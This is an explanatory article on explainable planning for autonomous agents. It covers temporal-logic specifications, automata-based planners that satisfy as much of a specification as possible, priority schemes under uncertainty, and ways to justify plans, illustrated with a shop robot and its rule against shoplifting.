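# Explainable Planning for Autonomous Agents: Justifying Plans Against Stated Specifications

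## What a plan, a specification and an explanation are

Explainable planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system that works out its actions in advance can explain them to people. Examples of such systems include an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission and a program that reconfigures an electricity network before the evening peak. Each searches a model of its surroundings for a course of action before it acts. If someone has also written a specification of what the system should achieve and what it must never do, the answer to a question such as "why did you do that?" can be based on that specification. Researchers disagree about what makes a good answer.

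### Planning in a model

A planner's model consists of states and actions. A state is the model's description of the situation at one moment, and an action takes the agent from one state to another. The usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, s₀, γ, L⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and s₀ is the state in which the agent starts. P gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. The discount factor γ, from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later outcomes count for less. L labels every state with the basic facts, or atomic propositions, that are true in it. Most MDPs also have a reward function, which scores each step, but Kasenberg and colleagues use explicit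 rules instead.

A plan is either a fixed list of actions or a rule for choosing an action in each state, usually called a policy. The trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through when it carries out the plan. In a deterministic environment, every probability in P is zero or one, so a plan has exactly one trajectory and either obeys a given rule or doesn't. In a stochastic environment, the same plan can produce many trajectories, some of which obey the rule and some of which don't. The planning method of Kasenberg and colleagues handles both kinds of environment, but their method for generating explanations requires a deterministic one.

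Their example is a toy environment called ShopWorld. A robot goes to a shop on its owner's behalf. The shop sells one item, and the robot has a certain amount of money. It can pick the item up, put it down, buy it or leave the store, and the trajectory ends once it has left. Five propositions label the states:

- onShelf: the item is on the shelf
- holding: the robot is holding the item
- canAfford: the robot has enough money for the item
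- bought: the robot bought the item at an earlier step
- leftStore: the robot is outside

The physics of ShopWorld allow the robot to leave the shop with an item it has not paid for, so if the designers don't want it to steal, they have to tell it not to.

### Saying what a trajectory should do

They can do that in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. LTL takes atomic propositions and the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that refer to later points in a sequence of states. The four main ones, with examples from the shop:

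- X ("next"): X holding is true if the robot is holding the item one step from now.
- G ("always"): G canAfford is true if the robot can afford the item now and at every later step.
- F ("eventually"): F leftStore is true if the robot is outside now or at some later step.
- U ("until"): (not leftStore) U bought is true if the robot stays inside at every step before the one at which bought becomes true.

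"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English because the second part has to come true at some point. A robot that waits in the shop forever without buying anything therefore fails the last formula. The operators can also be nested, and moving the brackets can change a formula's meaning. A robot that picks up the item, puts it back and walks out satisfies "F leftStore and F holding", since each part was true at some time, but not "F(leftStore and holding)", which needs both to be true at once.

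That second formula is the robot's goal in ShopWorld. The rule against shoplifting is G not(leftStore and holding and not bought), which means that the robot may not be outside at any step while holding an item it has not bought. Three short plans show how the goal and the rule interact.

| Actions | True in the final state | Goal | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up, buy, leave | leftStore, holding, bought | achieved | kept |
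| leave | leftStore, onShelf | missed | kept |
| pick up, leave | leftStore, holding | achieved | broken |

Kasenberg and colleagues rank the rule above the goal, so a robot with enough money follows the plan in the top row, and one without enough money just leaves.

The goal and the rule belong to different classes of formula, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to point at evidence. LTL formulas are true or false of infinite sequences, while real agents produce finite ones. Kupferman and Vardi (1999), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, connect the two by way of prefixes. A bad prefix for a formula is a finite sequence that no continuation can rescue: however it goes on, the formula comes out false. A good prefix is a finite sequence after which the formula is true whatever happens next. A formula is *safe* if every infinite sequence that violates it begins with a bad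 prefix, so that every violation shows within a finite time. It is *co-safe* if every infinite sequence that satisfies it begins with a good prefix, so that every success shows within a finite time. (Kasenberg and colleagues print these two definitions the wrong way round, though they classify their own examples correctly.)

The shoplifting rule is safe, because once the robot is on the pavement with an unpaid item, nothing it does later can undo the breach. The goal is co-safe, because it is permanently satisfied once the robot first steps outside with the item in hand. Some formulas are both, such as X holding, which one step can satisfy or violate. Others are neither. G F onShelf requires the item to be on the shelf infinitely often, which no finite stretch of behaviour can prove or refute. Kasenberg and colleagues exclude such formulas and think that little is lost, because the behaviour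 they want to explain is finite.

You can tell that a safe rule has been broken at the moment it happens, but you usually can't tell at any particular moment that it has been kept, because a robot that has stolen nothing so far might still steal something at the next step. In ShopWorld, an unbroken rule counts as kept only because the trajectory ends when the robot leaves.

Even a bad prefix may not make plain what went wrong. The longer version of Kupferman and Vardi's paper gives the formula G(p or (X q and X not q)). No state can make q both true and false, so the formula is equivalent to G p, and a single state without p violates it. But a person shown only that state has to notice the contradiction in the formula to see why the state is a violation. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix "informative" if it shows in full why the formula is violated. They expect formulas with violations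 that are hard to recognize in this way to be rare in practice, which may well be true of formulas that engineers write with care. The example still shows that correct evidence can be hard to understand, even in a logic with exact definitions.

### Three things that go by the name of explanation

Suppose the robot comes home without the item and its owner asks for an explanation. "It left the shop straight away" describes what the plan did. "It did not have enough money" gives a cause. A third answer is that the robot could have got the item only by stealing it, and the rule against stealing outranks the goal of getting it. This answer justifies the plan by its objectives. All three are true, but an owner who wanted one may be annoyed to get another.

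*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a dialogue system that separates description from justification. In one example, a robot is in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and it can afford only one of them. When asked "What did you do?", the system lists the robot's actions, which were picking up the glasses, buying them and leaving. When asked why it did not leave with everything, it replies that it could have done so, "but that would have broken more important rules".

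Some causes of an action lie inside the plan, where an early action makes a later one possible. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The action looks pointless then, but it was meant to keep the evening's peak supply within thermal limits, and by evening the load would have been too high to change the configuration. Other causes lie inside the planner, in the search procedure that found this plan first. Fox and colleagues doubt that people generally want to hear about this second kind. Many planners choose actions by an estimated distance to the goal, computed on a simplified version of the problem, and an English description of those steps would mean little to the person who asked.

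Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons a person acts on. For example, a finance minister has a normative reason to introduce a sugar tax if it will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

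This gap is narrower for a planner that optimises explicit specifications than for the minister, because the same formulas are used to pick the plan and to justify it. That is a large part of the approach's appeal, but it depends on the explanation drawing on the real objectives. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) rejects the idea that a plausible story made up after the fact should count as an explanation when the actual decision procedure is opaque, because an explanation has to give genuine insight into why the agent acted. He uses the term "justified agency" for a system that follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. His example is a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver defends himself by ranking one norm above others, as the shop robot does.

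Some writers ask more of a justification than that. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) hold in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that explanations describe how a decision was made, while justifications offer reasons meant to make it acceptable to the people it affects. They apply this framework to university admissions in France. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise want systems to explain why they are justified in what they do, as well as what they do. A justification by specifications is conditional by this standard, because it can only show that a plan is the best one available given certain goals and rules in a certain order of importance. It gives someone who rejects the goals or the order no reason to accept the plan, although it does show them exactly which goals or ordering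 they disagree with.

### Verification and validation

The same limit appears in engineering as the difference between verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a plan or system meets its specification. In formal verification, as Kupferman and Vardi describe it, engineers check that a mathematical model of the system meets a formula describing the desired property. Validation means checking whether the formula captures what people wanted.

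If an owner wants a robot to bring an item home and writes "F leftStore and F holding", the robot may pick up the item, put it back and leave. Verification would correctly pass that plan because it satisfies the formula. The mistake is in the formula itself, so checking the plan against it cannot reveal the problem. Somebody has to look at what the formula permits and notice that it is not what they meant. A proof about the model also does not guarantee that the plan will work in the real shop, where the item may be out of stock or the till broken.

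The field's vocabulary is not entirely consistent. VAL, a widely used program that Fox and colleagues recommend for comparing plans, is called a plan validator, but what it does is verification in the sense used here. It executes a plan against the model, checks whether each action's preconditions hold and scores the result by a chosen metric.

### How the field began

Programs that explain their own conclusions are much older than explainable planning. Early expert systems recorded their chains of inference and could display them on request, and by the 1990s some simulated military agents could give reasons for their decisions. The recent wave of work began in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, introduced a programme on explainable AI. It focused mainly on machine learning, whose models people could use without being able to see how they worked. Fox and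 colleagues responded in 2017 that planning was better suited to explanation, because planners work from explicit models that users can share, and their choices are transparent at least to the programmers.

They listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else?
3. Why is your way better than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan now?
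6. Why don't I need to replan now?

Fox and colleagues also tried some of these on a problem with two planetary rovers, with mixed results. To explain why one rover took a rock sample, they ruled out that action and ran the planner again. The new plan gave every task to the other rover and took 63 time units instead of 53. "Because otherwise the plan is worse" is therefore a correct answer, but they conceded that it is not very satisfactory. The details of the problem provided a more helpful reason. The first rover could not reach the soil sample, and only the second had a suitable camera for the picture the mission needed, so the rock sample was the only job the first rover could do.

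Three years later, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveyed the field, which by then had a regular workshop at the main planning conference. The survey treats an explanation as an answer to "why this plan?" or "why not that one?", where "that one" is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. A successful answer lets the questioner verify that the foil does not solve the problem, or that it does but is no better than the actual plan. This is a demanding standard because the questioner must be able to do the checking. The survey also distinguishes between the end user, the designer of the model and the designer of the algorithm, who may need quite different answers.

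Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most research on explainable AI relied only on the researchers' own sense of what a good explanation is, and ignored findings from psychology and philosophy on how people explain things to each other. Planning researchers have since defended at least four views of what the person asking needs. The first is that a specification people can read already explains the plan, since anyone can check the plan against it. The second is that a plan is justified only by comparison, when the best alternative does no better by the same specifications. The third is that people often ask for more than is possible, so they need to see which of their goals conflict. The fourth, model reconciliation, is that a sound plan looks wrong to someone who misunderstands the task, and a good explanation corrects the misunderstanding.

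## How to build a plan that satisfies as much of the specification as possible

All four views assume that a planner has already used the specifications to find a plan. Finding a plan is harder than checking one, because the planner has to compare a huge number of possible trajectories, and often none of them satisfies every formula. For example, a robot with no money cannot both bring the item home and obey the rule against stealing. Just reporting failure would be of little use here, so the planner needs a way to work out which compromise is best.

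Kasenberg and colleagues turn each formula in the specification into an automaton, combine the automata with the environment model, score trajectories on every formula, and search for the plan with the best scores.

### Turning each formula into an automaton

A finite automaton consists of a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. The input at each step is the set of propositions that are true at that point in the trajectory, and the automaton's state records the trajectory's progress toward satisfying one formula. Some states are "accepting", which here means that the trajectory has satisfied the formula and nothing the robot does later can change that.

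The automaton for the ShopWorld goal, F(leftStore and holding), needs only two states. It starts in a waiting state and stays there until leftStore and holding are true at the same step, then moves to its accepting state and remains there. The automaton for the shoplifting rule also has two states, but it detects failure, moving to its accepting state the first time the robot is outside with an item it has not bought. So the automaton for a co-safe formula accepts good prefixes, and the one for a safe formula accepts bad prefixes.

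Formulas that are neither safe nor co-safe, such as G F onShelf, need a different kind of automaton, a Büchi automaton, which reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Kasenberg and colleagues don't need these automata, but planners for robots that patrol indefinitely do.

### Combining the automata with the environment

The current state of the environment does not always contain enough information to plan with. For example, under the badly worded goal "F leftStore and F holding", a robot that is outside while the item is on the shelf has satisfied the formula only if it picked the item up at some earlier step. The automaton's state records whether this happened, but the environment's state does not.

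The planner therefore works in a product environment, whose states have the form (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is a state of the original environment and q₁ to qₙ are the current states of the n automata. When the robot acts, s changes with the same probabilities as in the original environment, and each automaton reads the labels of the new s and updates its own state. The product state contains everything about the past that matters to the formulas, so a plan only needs to specify an action for each product state.

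### Scoring the result

The satisfaction vector has one entry for each formula. The entry is 1 if the formula is co-safe and its automaton is in an accepting state, −1 if the formula is safe and its automaton is in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. In other words, 1 means that the robot has achieved a goal and −1 means that it has broken a rule. These are the vectors for the three short plans in ShopWorld, with the goal first and the rule second:

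| Plan | Satisfaction vector | Possible without money? |
|---|---|---|
| leave | (0, 0) | yes |
| pick up, leave | (1, −1) | yes |
| pick up, buy, leave | (1, 0) | no |

This scoring is coarse. A goal counts as 0 whether the robot can still achieve it or has lost it for good. A broken rule counts as −1 whether the robot has broken it once or fifty times, so after the first breach the robot has no further reason to obey it. An earlier version of the planner, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), used a penalty that depended on time steps instead. The newer version partly restores the distinction between one breach and several by giving each object in the shop its own copy of the rule, so stealing two items is worse than stealing one.

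Standard planning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards collected along the way, whereas the satisfaction vector describes the end of a trajectory. Kasenberg and colleagues connect the two by making the reward for each step equal to the change in the vector:

R(s, a, s′) = Sat(s′) − Sat(s)

Here s and s′ are the product states before and after action a. When you add these rewards over a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final vector minus the initial one. The robot cannot affect the initial vector, so the plan with the best total reward also has the best final vector. For example, a robot that picks up the item and walks out receives (0, 0) for the first action and (1, −1) for the second.

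It remains to say which of two vectors is better. Each formula has a priority, which is a whole number, and a weight. To compare two plans, the planner starts at the highest priority level, multiplies each entry at that level by its weight and adds up the results. If one plan has a higher total, it wins, whatever happens at the lower levels. If the totals are equal, the planner moves down a level. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic comparison, because dictionaries order words in the same way. (Kasenberg and colleagues write it as a matrix with a row for each level. Their printed definition is one row short if priorities start at 0, as they do in ShopWorld.)

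Weights matter only between goals of the same priority. Suppose goals A, B and C have the same priority and weights of 5, 3 and 1. A robot that can achieve either A alone or both B and C will choose A, since 5 is more than 3 + 1.

In ShopWorld, the rule has priority 1, the goal has priority 0, and both weights are 1. With scores written as (goal, rule), a robot without money can leave for (0, 0) or shoplift for (1, −1). It leaves because 0 is better than −1 on the higher-priority rule, so the goal score doesn't affect the choice. A robot with money can also buy the item for (1, 0), which is better than leaving because it scores the same on the rule and higher on the goal.

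### Finding the best plan

With only three plans, you can compare the vectors directly. For larger problems, Kasenberg and colleagues use value iteration, a standard algorithm that calculates each state's value, the best total reward the agent can expect from that state on. It starts with every value at zero and repeatedly updates each state. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, and it keeps the best result as the state's new value. It stops when the values no longer change.

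You can find the same values in ShopWorld by working backwards from the exit, for a robot with enough money:

- Outside the shop, the trajectory is over and the value is (0, 0).
- Inside, holding a paid item, leaving earns (1, 0).
- Inside, holding an unpaid item, leaving earns (1, −1). Buying earns nothing immediately but leads to a state worth (1, 0), so the value is (1, 0).
- At the start, leaving earns (0, 0) and picking up the item leads to a state worth (1, 0), so the robot picks it up.

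In the third of these states, putting the item back on the shelf leads to the starting state, which is also worth (1, 0), so it ties with buying. A planner that broke the tie the wrong way would have the robot pick up the item and put it back forever, without ever collecting the reward. For the robot without money, leaving straight away scores (0, 0), but so does picking the item up, putting it back and then leaving. Kasenberg and colleagues mention a simple remedy, which is to add a reward of −1 for every step at a priority below all the formulas. The planner then chooses the shortest of the plans that are otherwise equally good. As a result, some features of a plan have nothing to do with the goal or the rule. If someone asks the robot without money why it left without picking up the item, the true answer is that this saved two steps.

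### The cost in size

The main drawback is the size of the product environment. Its number of states is the number of environment states multiplied by the number of states in each automaton. An environment with 1,000 states and ten formulas, each with a three-state automaton, gives 1,000 × 3¹⁰, or about 59 million product states. An eleventh such formula would raise this to 177 million. Many of these states may be unreachable, but Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of specifications and that it would scale poorly to large problems. Even in ShopWorld, a shop that sold ten items would need ten goals and ten rules, whose two-state automata have 2²⁰ combinations of states, or just over a million.

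Even a single formula can take a lot of computation. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) plan with a version of LTL for finite sequences, whose automata are, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They add that translating formulas into automata is manageable for the formulas common in robotics. The number of formulas is therefore often the bigger problem. This is awkward for explanation, because splitting a long specification into many short ones may make it easier to discuss but doesn't make it easier to plan with.

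### Strict priorities when outcomes are uncertain

In a stochastic environment, a plan's satisfaction vector becomes an average over its possible trajectories. Kasenberg and colleagues apply the priorities to these averages. They do not discuss the consequence that even a small chance of breaking a higher-priority rule can outweigh certain success at a lower-priority goal. Suppose the bank cancels one payment in a thousand just as the robot walks out of the door, so the item counts as unpaid. Buying the item now has the average vector (1, −0.001), because it always achieves the goal and has a 0.001 chance of breaking the rule. Leaving empty-handed still has the vector (0, 0). The rule has higher priority and 0 beats −0.001, so the robot never buys anything.

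This has some merit. People give a rule strict priority because they don't want a machine to trade it off against other goals, and a planner that accepted a small risk of breaking the rule would be doing that. If the rule were about injuring people instead of shoplifting, many would object to a hidden calculation of how many errands are worth one injury. Small risks also add up. A thousand robots that each make one trip a day would, on average, take one item a day without paying.

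The argument against a strict priority order is that real robots can rarely reduce a risk to exactly zero. If every available plan carries some risk of breaking the top rule, the lower priorities matter only when two plans have exactly the same risk. That may almost never happen, in which case most of the specification would have no effect on what the robot does. The planner would reject a plan that achieves every goal with a risk of 0.00100 in favor of one that achieves nothing with a risk of 0.00099, even though a difference that small is likely to be an error in its probability estimates.

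Replacing priorities with large weights does not always give the same behaviour. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that a weight greater than the sum of all the lower ones could in principle imitate a higher priority. That works in a deterministic environment, where keeping a rule instead of breaking it always changes its entry by a full 1, but it can fail when outcomes depend on chance. If the rule has a weight of 2, the goal has a weight of 1, and buying the item carries a 0.001 chance of breaking the rule, buying scores 1 − 0.002 = 0.998 and the robot goes ahead. The rule's weight would have to exceed 1,000 to stop it. Some weight is large enough for any one finite model, but it depends on the smallest difference in risk between plans, which the person writing the specification is unlikely to know.

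A single number can represent only some strict rankings. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which applies strict rankings to robot motion, defines a utility function as one that gives every option a number so that the numbers are in the same order as the options. Such a function exists for strict priorities over vectors of 1s, 0s and −1s, but not for strict priorities over averages that can take any real value.

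Another option is to set a limit on the risk. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, describe earlier work that minimises cost while keeping the probability of satisfying the formula above a threshold. With a limit of one breach in a hundred trips, the shop robot would buy the item. The disadvantage, as they note, is that the designer has to choose the threshold beforehand. The planner also has no reason to reduce the risk further once it is within the limit.

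Researchers still use strict rankings when outcomes are uncertain. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), for example, ranks several costs this way for a stochastic system that must also satisfy an LTL formula. But a threshold or an explicit weight seems more sensible for rules that a robot is very likely, but not certain, to keep. Both require someone to state how much risk is acceptable, and an honest justification of the plan has to include that number.

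### Adding up the formulas that a plan satisfies

There are several other ways to define "as much as possible". *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives each formula a reward and looks for the trajectory whose satisfied formulas have the largest total. In one example, a car leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. The paper's environments are deterministic, so rewards can safely reproduce strict priorities. With four ranked formulas, rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough because each exceeds the sum of those below it.

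A straightforward algorithm checks every subset of the formulas for a trajectory that satisfies all of them, and keeps the satisfiable subset with the highest reward. For n formulas this can take 2ⁿ searches, or 1,024 for ten formulas. Tůmová and colleagues instead build one Büchi automaton for all the formulas, with the rewards attached to its transitions, and search its product with the environment once. If the product has size P, the search takes time proportional to P log P at worst. P can still grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas, but they argue that individual formulas are usually short and that their automata are often much smaller than the worst case.

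Specifications can use any LTL formula, including instructions to visit a place infinitely often, so the plans go on forever. The planner describes an infinite trajectory as a lasso, which is a path to some state followed by a cycle that the robot repeats.

*What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (Rahmani and O'Kane, 2020) combines a ranked list of soft formulas with a hard formula that every plan must satisfy. A hard formula is stricter than a top priority because the algorithm returns no plan if it cannot satisfy the hard formula, whereas a planner that uses only priorities still returns the least bad plan when every possible plan breaks a top-priority rule.

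Rahmani and O'Kane give the example of a hospital robot that must keep delivering first aid supplies and medicine and reporting for maintenance. It also has four soft constraints, including never carrying first aid items and medicine together and always picking up both when leaving the warehouse. The planner took 201.5 seconds to find a plan that satisfies the first and third constraints on the list. The plan is optimal in the constraints it satisfies but may be longer than necessary. Rahmani and O'Kane prove that finding the shortest optimal lasso is NP-hard, as is getting within a fixed multiple of its length, so no known algorithm does either efficiently in general. In tests on random graphs, their fast method produced lassos a little over twice the shortest length on average. On the hospital problem, an exhaustive search for the shortest lasso had not finished after 15 hours.

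Their second example, an entertainment robot in a retirement home, shows that replanning after a change in the ranking can be quick. The first plan took 21.91 seconds, mostly to build the product. When they swapped the last two constraints in the ranking, they reused the product and had a new plan in 0.02 seconds. A user could therefore see almost immediately what the robot would do under different priorities, as long as the formulas stay the same.

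### Partial credit within a formula

Scoring a plan by the formulas it satisfies gives no credit for nearly satisfying one. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to stay off the carpets until it reaches a pair of slippers, written as (not carpet) U slippers. The only way to the slippers is over a carpet, so the robot cannot satisfy the formula. It can either stay where it is or cross one carpet and reach the slippers.

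The solution is to measure how far a trajectory is from satisfying the specification. The user gives each proposition a penalty, in this case 1 for carpet and 10 for slippers. The planner compares the labels along the robot's path with those of an ideal path of the same length that would satisfy the formula, and adds up the penalties for the propositions that differ. The distance is the lowest total over all the ideal paths. If the robot crosses the carpet, its path differs from an ideal one only at the carpet, so the distance is 1. If it stays put, the slippers are missing and the distance is 10, so the robot crosses the carpet.

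A planner that only checks whether the trajectory satisfies the formula scores both plans 0. If it breaks ties by choosing the shortest plan, the robot stays where it is, while a planner using the other measure chooses the other plan.

The result can even depend on how someone writes the task. The formula is logically equivalent to a pair of simpler requirements, "reach the slippers at some point" and "stay off the carpets unless you have reached the slippers". Suppose a planner like the one Tůmová and colleagues describe assigns these requirements rewards of 10 and 1, respectively.

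| Measure | Stay put | Cross one carpet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| one formula, satisfied or not | 0 | 0 | tie |
| two formulas, total reward | 1 | 10 | cross |
| distance to satisfaction | 10 | 1 | cross |

Splitting the formula does not affect which trajectories satisfy the whole specification, but it changes what the robot does when no trajectory can. Predicting the robot's behaviour requires knowing the measure and how the specification is divided into formulas, as well as what the formulas mean.

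Lahijanian and colleagues offer two ways to combine the penalties for several differences at the same step. Adding them suits independent tasks, and taking the highest suits tasks where missing several is no worse than missing the most important one. They tested the planner on a simulated car-like robot that had to visit five places in order, two of which were behind closed doors. The robot skipped those two, which had penalties of 1 and 3, and visited the other three, so its plan was at a distance of 4 from the specification. Planning took about 4 seconds on average. When the robot had to discover the closed doors and plan again each time, the total was about 23 seconds.

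Lacerda and colleagues deal with partial success in stochastic environments. In their example, a security robot should check every office in a building, but some doors may be closed. The planner first maximises the probability of completing the whole task. Among plans that do this equally well, it maximises progress, so a robot that can't check every office still checks as many as it can. It then minimises cost among the plans that remain.

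The order matters because each aim alone can produce absurd plans. If the robot only has to minimise the cost of finishing, its best plan may be to make the task impossible as soon as it can, since failure often has a lower cost than success. If it only has to maximise progress, it may choose a plan that is very likely to get close to completing the task but has no chance of completing it.

Lacerda and colleagues measure progress by the distance to an accepting state in the automaton. An accepting state has distance 0. For any other state, they add 1/k to the distance of each possible next state, where k is the number of different inputs that cause the move, and take the smallest result. They use 1/k because they assume that a move is easier to bring about when more inputs cause it. If no path leads to an accepting state, the distance is the total number of states in the automaton. The robot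 earns progress whenever it moves to a state with a smaller distance and cannot return to the state it left.

This measure works well for a round of visits but would not help with the slippers. The first step onto a carpet puts the automaton in a state from which it can never accept, so reaching the slippers afterwards does not count as progress. The measure also depends only on the structure of the formula, so it does not reflect which offices the owner cares about most.

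The original algorithm took about nine minutes on a problem with roughly 20,000 product states and 100,000 transitions. *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) reduced this to about ten seconds with a form of value iteration that keeps a separate table of values for each of the three aims. The method shares the weakness of strict priorities. Because it uses the lower aims only to break exact ties, a plan with a 0.901 chance of success ranks above one with a 0.900 chance, even if the first plan has ten times the cost.

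### Ranked alternatives and priced substitutes

Sometimes users can say in advance what they would settle for. Li and colleagues let users write ordered alternatives, such as "reach b if possible, and otherwise reach a or c". Each outcome gets a dissatisfaction score. With two alternatives, the score is 1/3 if the robot reaches b, 2/3 if it only reaches a or c, and 1 if it reaches none of them. The planner minimises the average score.

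The test used an 8 × 8 grid where the robot sometimes slips sideways and can get stuck in holes. From most starting positions, the robot had a better chance of reaching b with the ordered version than with a formula that simply required a, b or c.

Tiny risks can't dominate an average score, but the average imposes an exchange rate between outcomes that the user never chose. If lower scores are better, a plan that reaches b with probability p, and otherwise reaches nothing, has an average score of 1 − 2p/3, while a plan that is certain to reach a scores 2/3. The planner will therefore gamble on b whenever p is above one half. If the user adds a third alternative at the bottom of the list, the scores become 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and the planner gambles only when p is above two thirds. It has become more cautious because of an option that neither plan uses, and the user can't learn any of this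 from the words "if possible".

Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, ask users to set a penalty for each way of relaxing a task. In their example, a robot has to get bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If it can't, the user will accept bread from the nearest bakery for a penalty of 5, ice cream from the nearest shop for a penalty of 7, or no ice cream for a penalty of 12. The planner minimises the length of the route plus λ times the total penalty, where λ sets how much penalties count relative to distance.

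To keep the problem manageable, Kamale and colleagues create states of the product environment only as the search reaches them. They search with A*, which always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate is the remaining distance in the automaton, multiplied by a scaling factor. A* is certain to find the cheapest plan if the estimate is never higher than the true remaining cost. A large scaling factor can make it higher, and the search is then faster but may miss the cheapest plan. Any plan it returns still satisfies the task or a relaxation that the user has allowed.

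They tried the method on a New York City road network with 378,040 nodes. The largest problem had about 54 million product states, close to the 59 million in the earlier calculation. Using the estimate cut the search time from 49 minutes to four and a half, but the plan cost 21 per cent more. On the simplest task, the estimate cut the time from 8.3 to 3.8 seconds, and the plan was still optimal.

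The New York tests also show how easy it is to set penalties badly. Kamale and colleagues set λ to 1 and used penalties of 3 and 5, while the totals being minimized ran to tens of thousands. With these settings, the planner chooses a substitute whenever it shortens the route by more than a few units, so the penalties affect the choice only between routes of almost equal length. A user who regards substitutes as a last resort would have to set λ much higher.

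## The view that a readable specification already explains the plan

Anyone who can read the ShopWorld rule G not(leftStore and holding and not bought) knows that a robot following it will not carry an unpaid item out of the shop, whichever plan it picks. The robot can always keep the rule because it can always leave empty-handed. The reader doesn't need to know how the planner searches or to have watched the robot at work. On the first view of explanation, that is enough. The formula is short, its symbols have fixed meanings and the planner chooses plans to satisfy it, so a reader can work out what the robot will and won't do.

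The meanings are fixed because LTL builds the truth of a formula from the truth of its parts. Two people who apply the definitions correctly to the same trajectory must therefore reach the same verdict. Neider and Roy (2025) survey methods for learning LTL formulas in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*. They name precision and interpretability as LTL's two main attractions, and credit interpretability with LTL's spread from verification into planning and reinforcement learning.

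Reward functions are harder to read. Suppose a designer gives the robot 10 points for leaving with the item and takes away 8 for stealing it. A robot without money scores 2 by stealing the item and 0 by leaving without it, so it steals, even though the penalty looks like a rule against theft. To predict this, a reader has to work out which behaviour has the highest total, which in a large environment means solving the planning problem. Designers make such mistakes often enough to check for them automatically. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a check that flags training runs in which the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes its task less than 20 per cent of the time. Neural networks are even harder to read, because their behaviour depends on many numerical weights that have no individual meanings.

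Kasenberg and colleagues' planner also uses rewards internally, but it derives them from the formulas, so a reader can ignore the rewards. The view assumes that people read formulas correctly, which experiments can test.

### Reading the rules one moment at a time

A long specification is hard to apply by eye, even for someone who understands every line. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, propose a method that takes a finished trajectory and a set of rules and gives the status of each rule at any chosen step:

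- Active: the trajectory satisfies the rule, the rule's trigger (if it has one) has occurred, and what happens from this step on still matters to it.
- Satisfied: this is the last step at which the rule is active.
- Inactive: the trajectory satisfies the rule, but the rule has no bearing on this step, because it is already complete or because nothing triggered it.
- Violated: the trajectory breaks the rule.

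Their main example is an agent that walks through a muddy yard into a house. Here is a five-step version with two rules. Rule 1 is F inside. Rule 2 is G(muddy → (not inside W wiped)), where the arrow means "if … then" and W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require its second part ever to come true. Rule 2 means that whenever the agent is muddy, it must stay outside until it has wiped its feet.

| Step | True at this step | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Duty to stay outside until wiped |
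|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | outside | active | active | not triggered |
| 1 | outside, muddy | active | active | active |
| 2 | outside, wiped | active | active | satisfied |
| 3 | outside, inside (the doorway) | satisfied | active | inactive |
| 4 | inside | inactive | satisfied | inactive |

The overall status of rule 2 is not much help, because a rule that begins with "always" is active until the trajectory ends. The last column is more useful because it shows that the mud at step 1 created a duty, which the agent fulfilled at step 2. The method produces this column by splitting each formula into a tree of sub-formulas and calculating a status for every branch.

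A rule's status at each step depends on what happens later. If the agent had gone inside without wiping its feet, rule 2 would count as violated at all five steps, including step 0, before there was any mud. Brindise and Langbort also test the rule "if the agent is eventually inside, it eventually washes" on a 12-step walk. The method marks it as satisfied at step 0, although the agent doesn't reach the house until step 8 or the sink until step 11. They concede that this is unintuitive, and suggest asking about the two halves of the rule separately.

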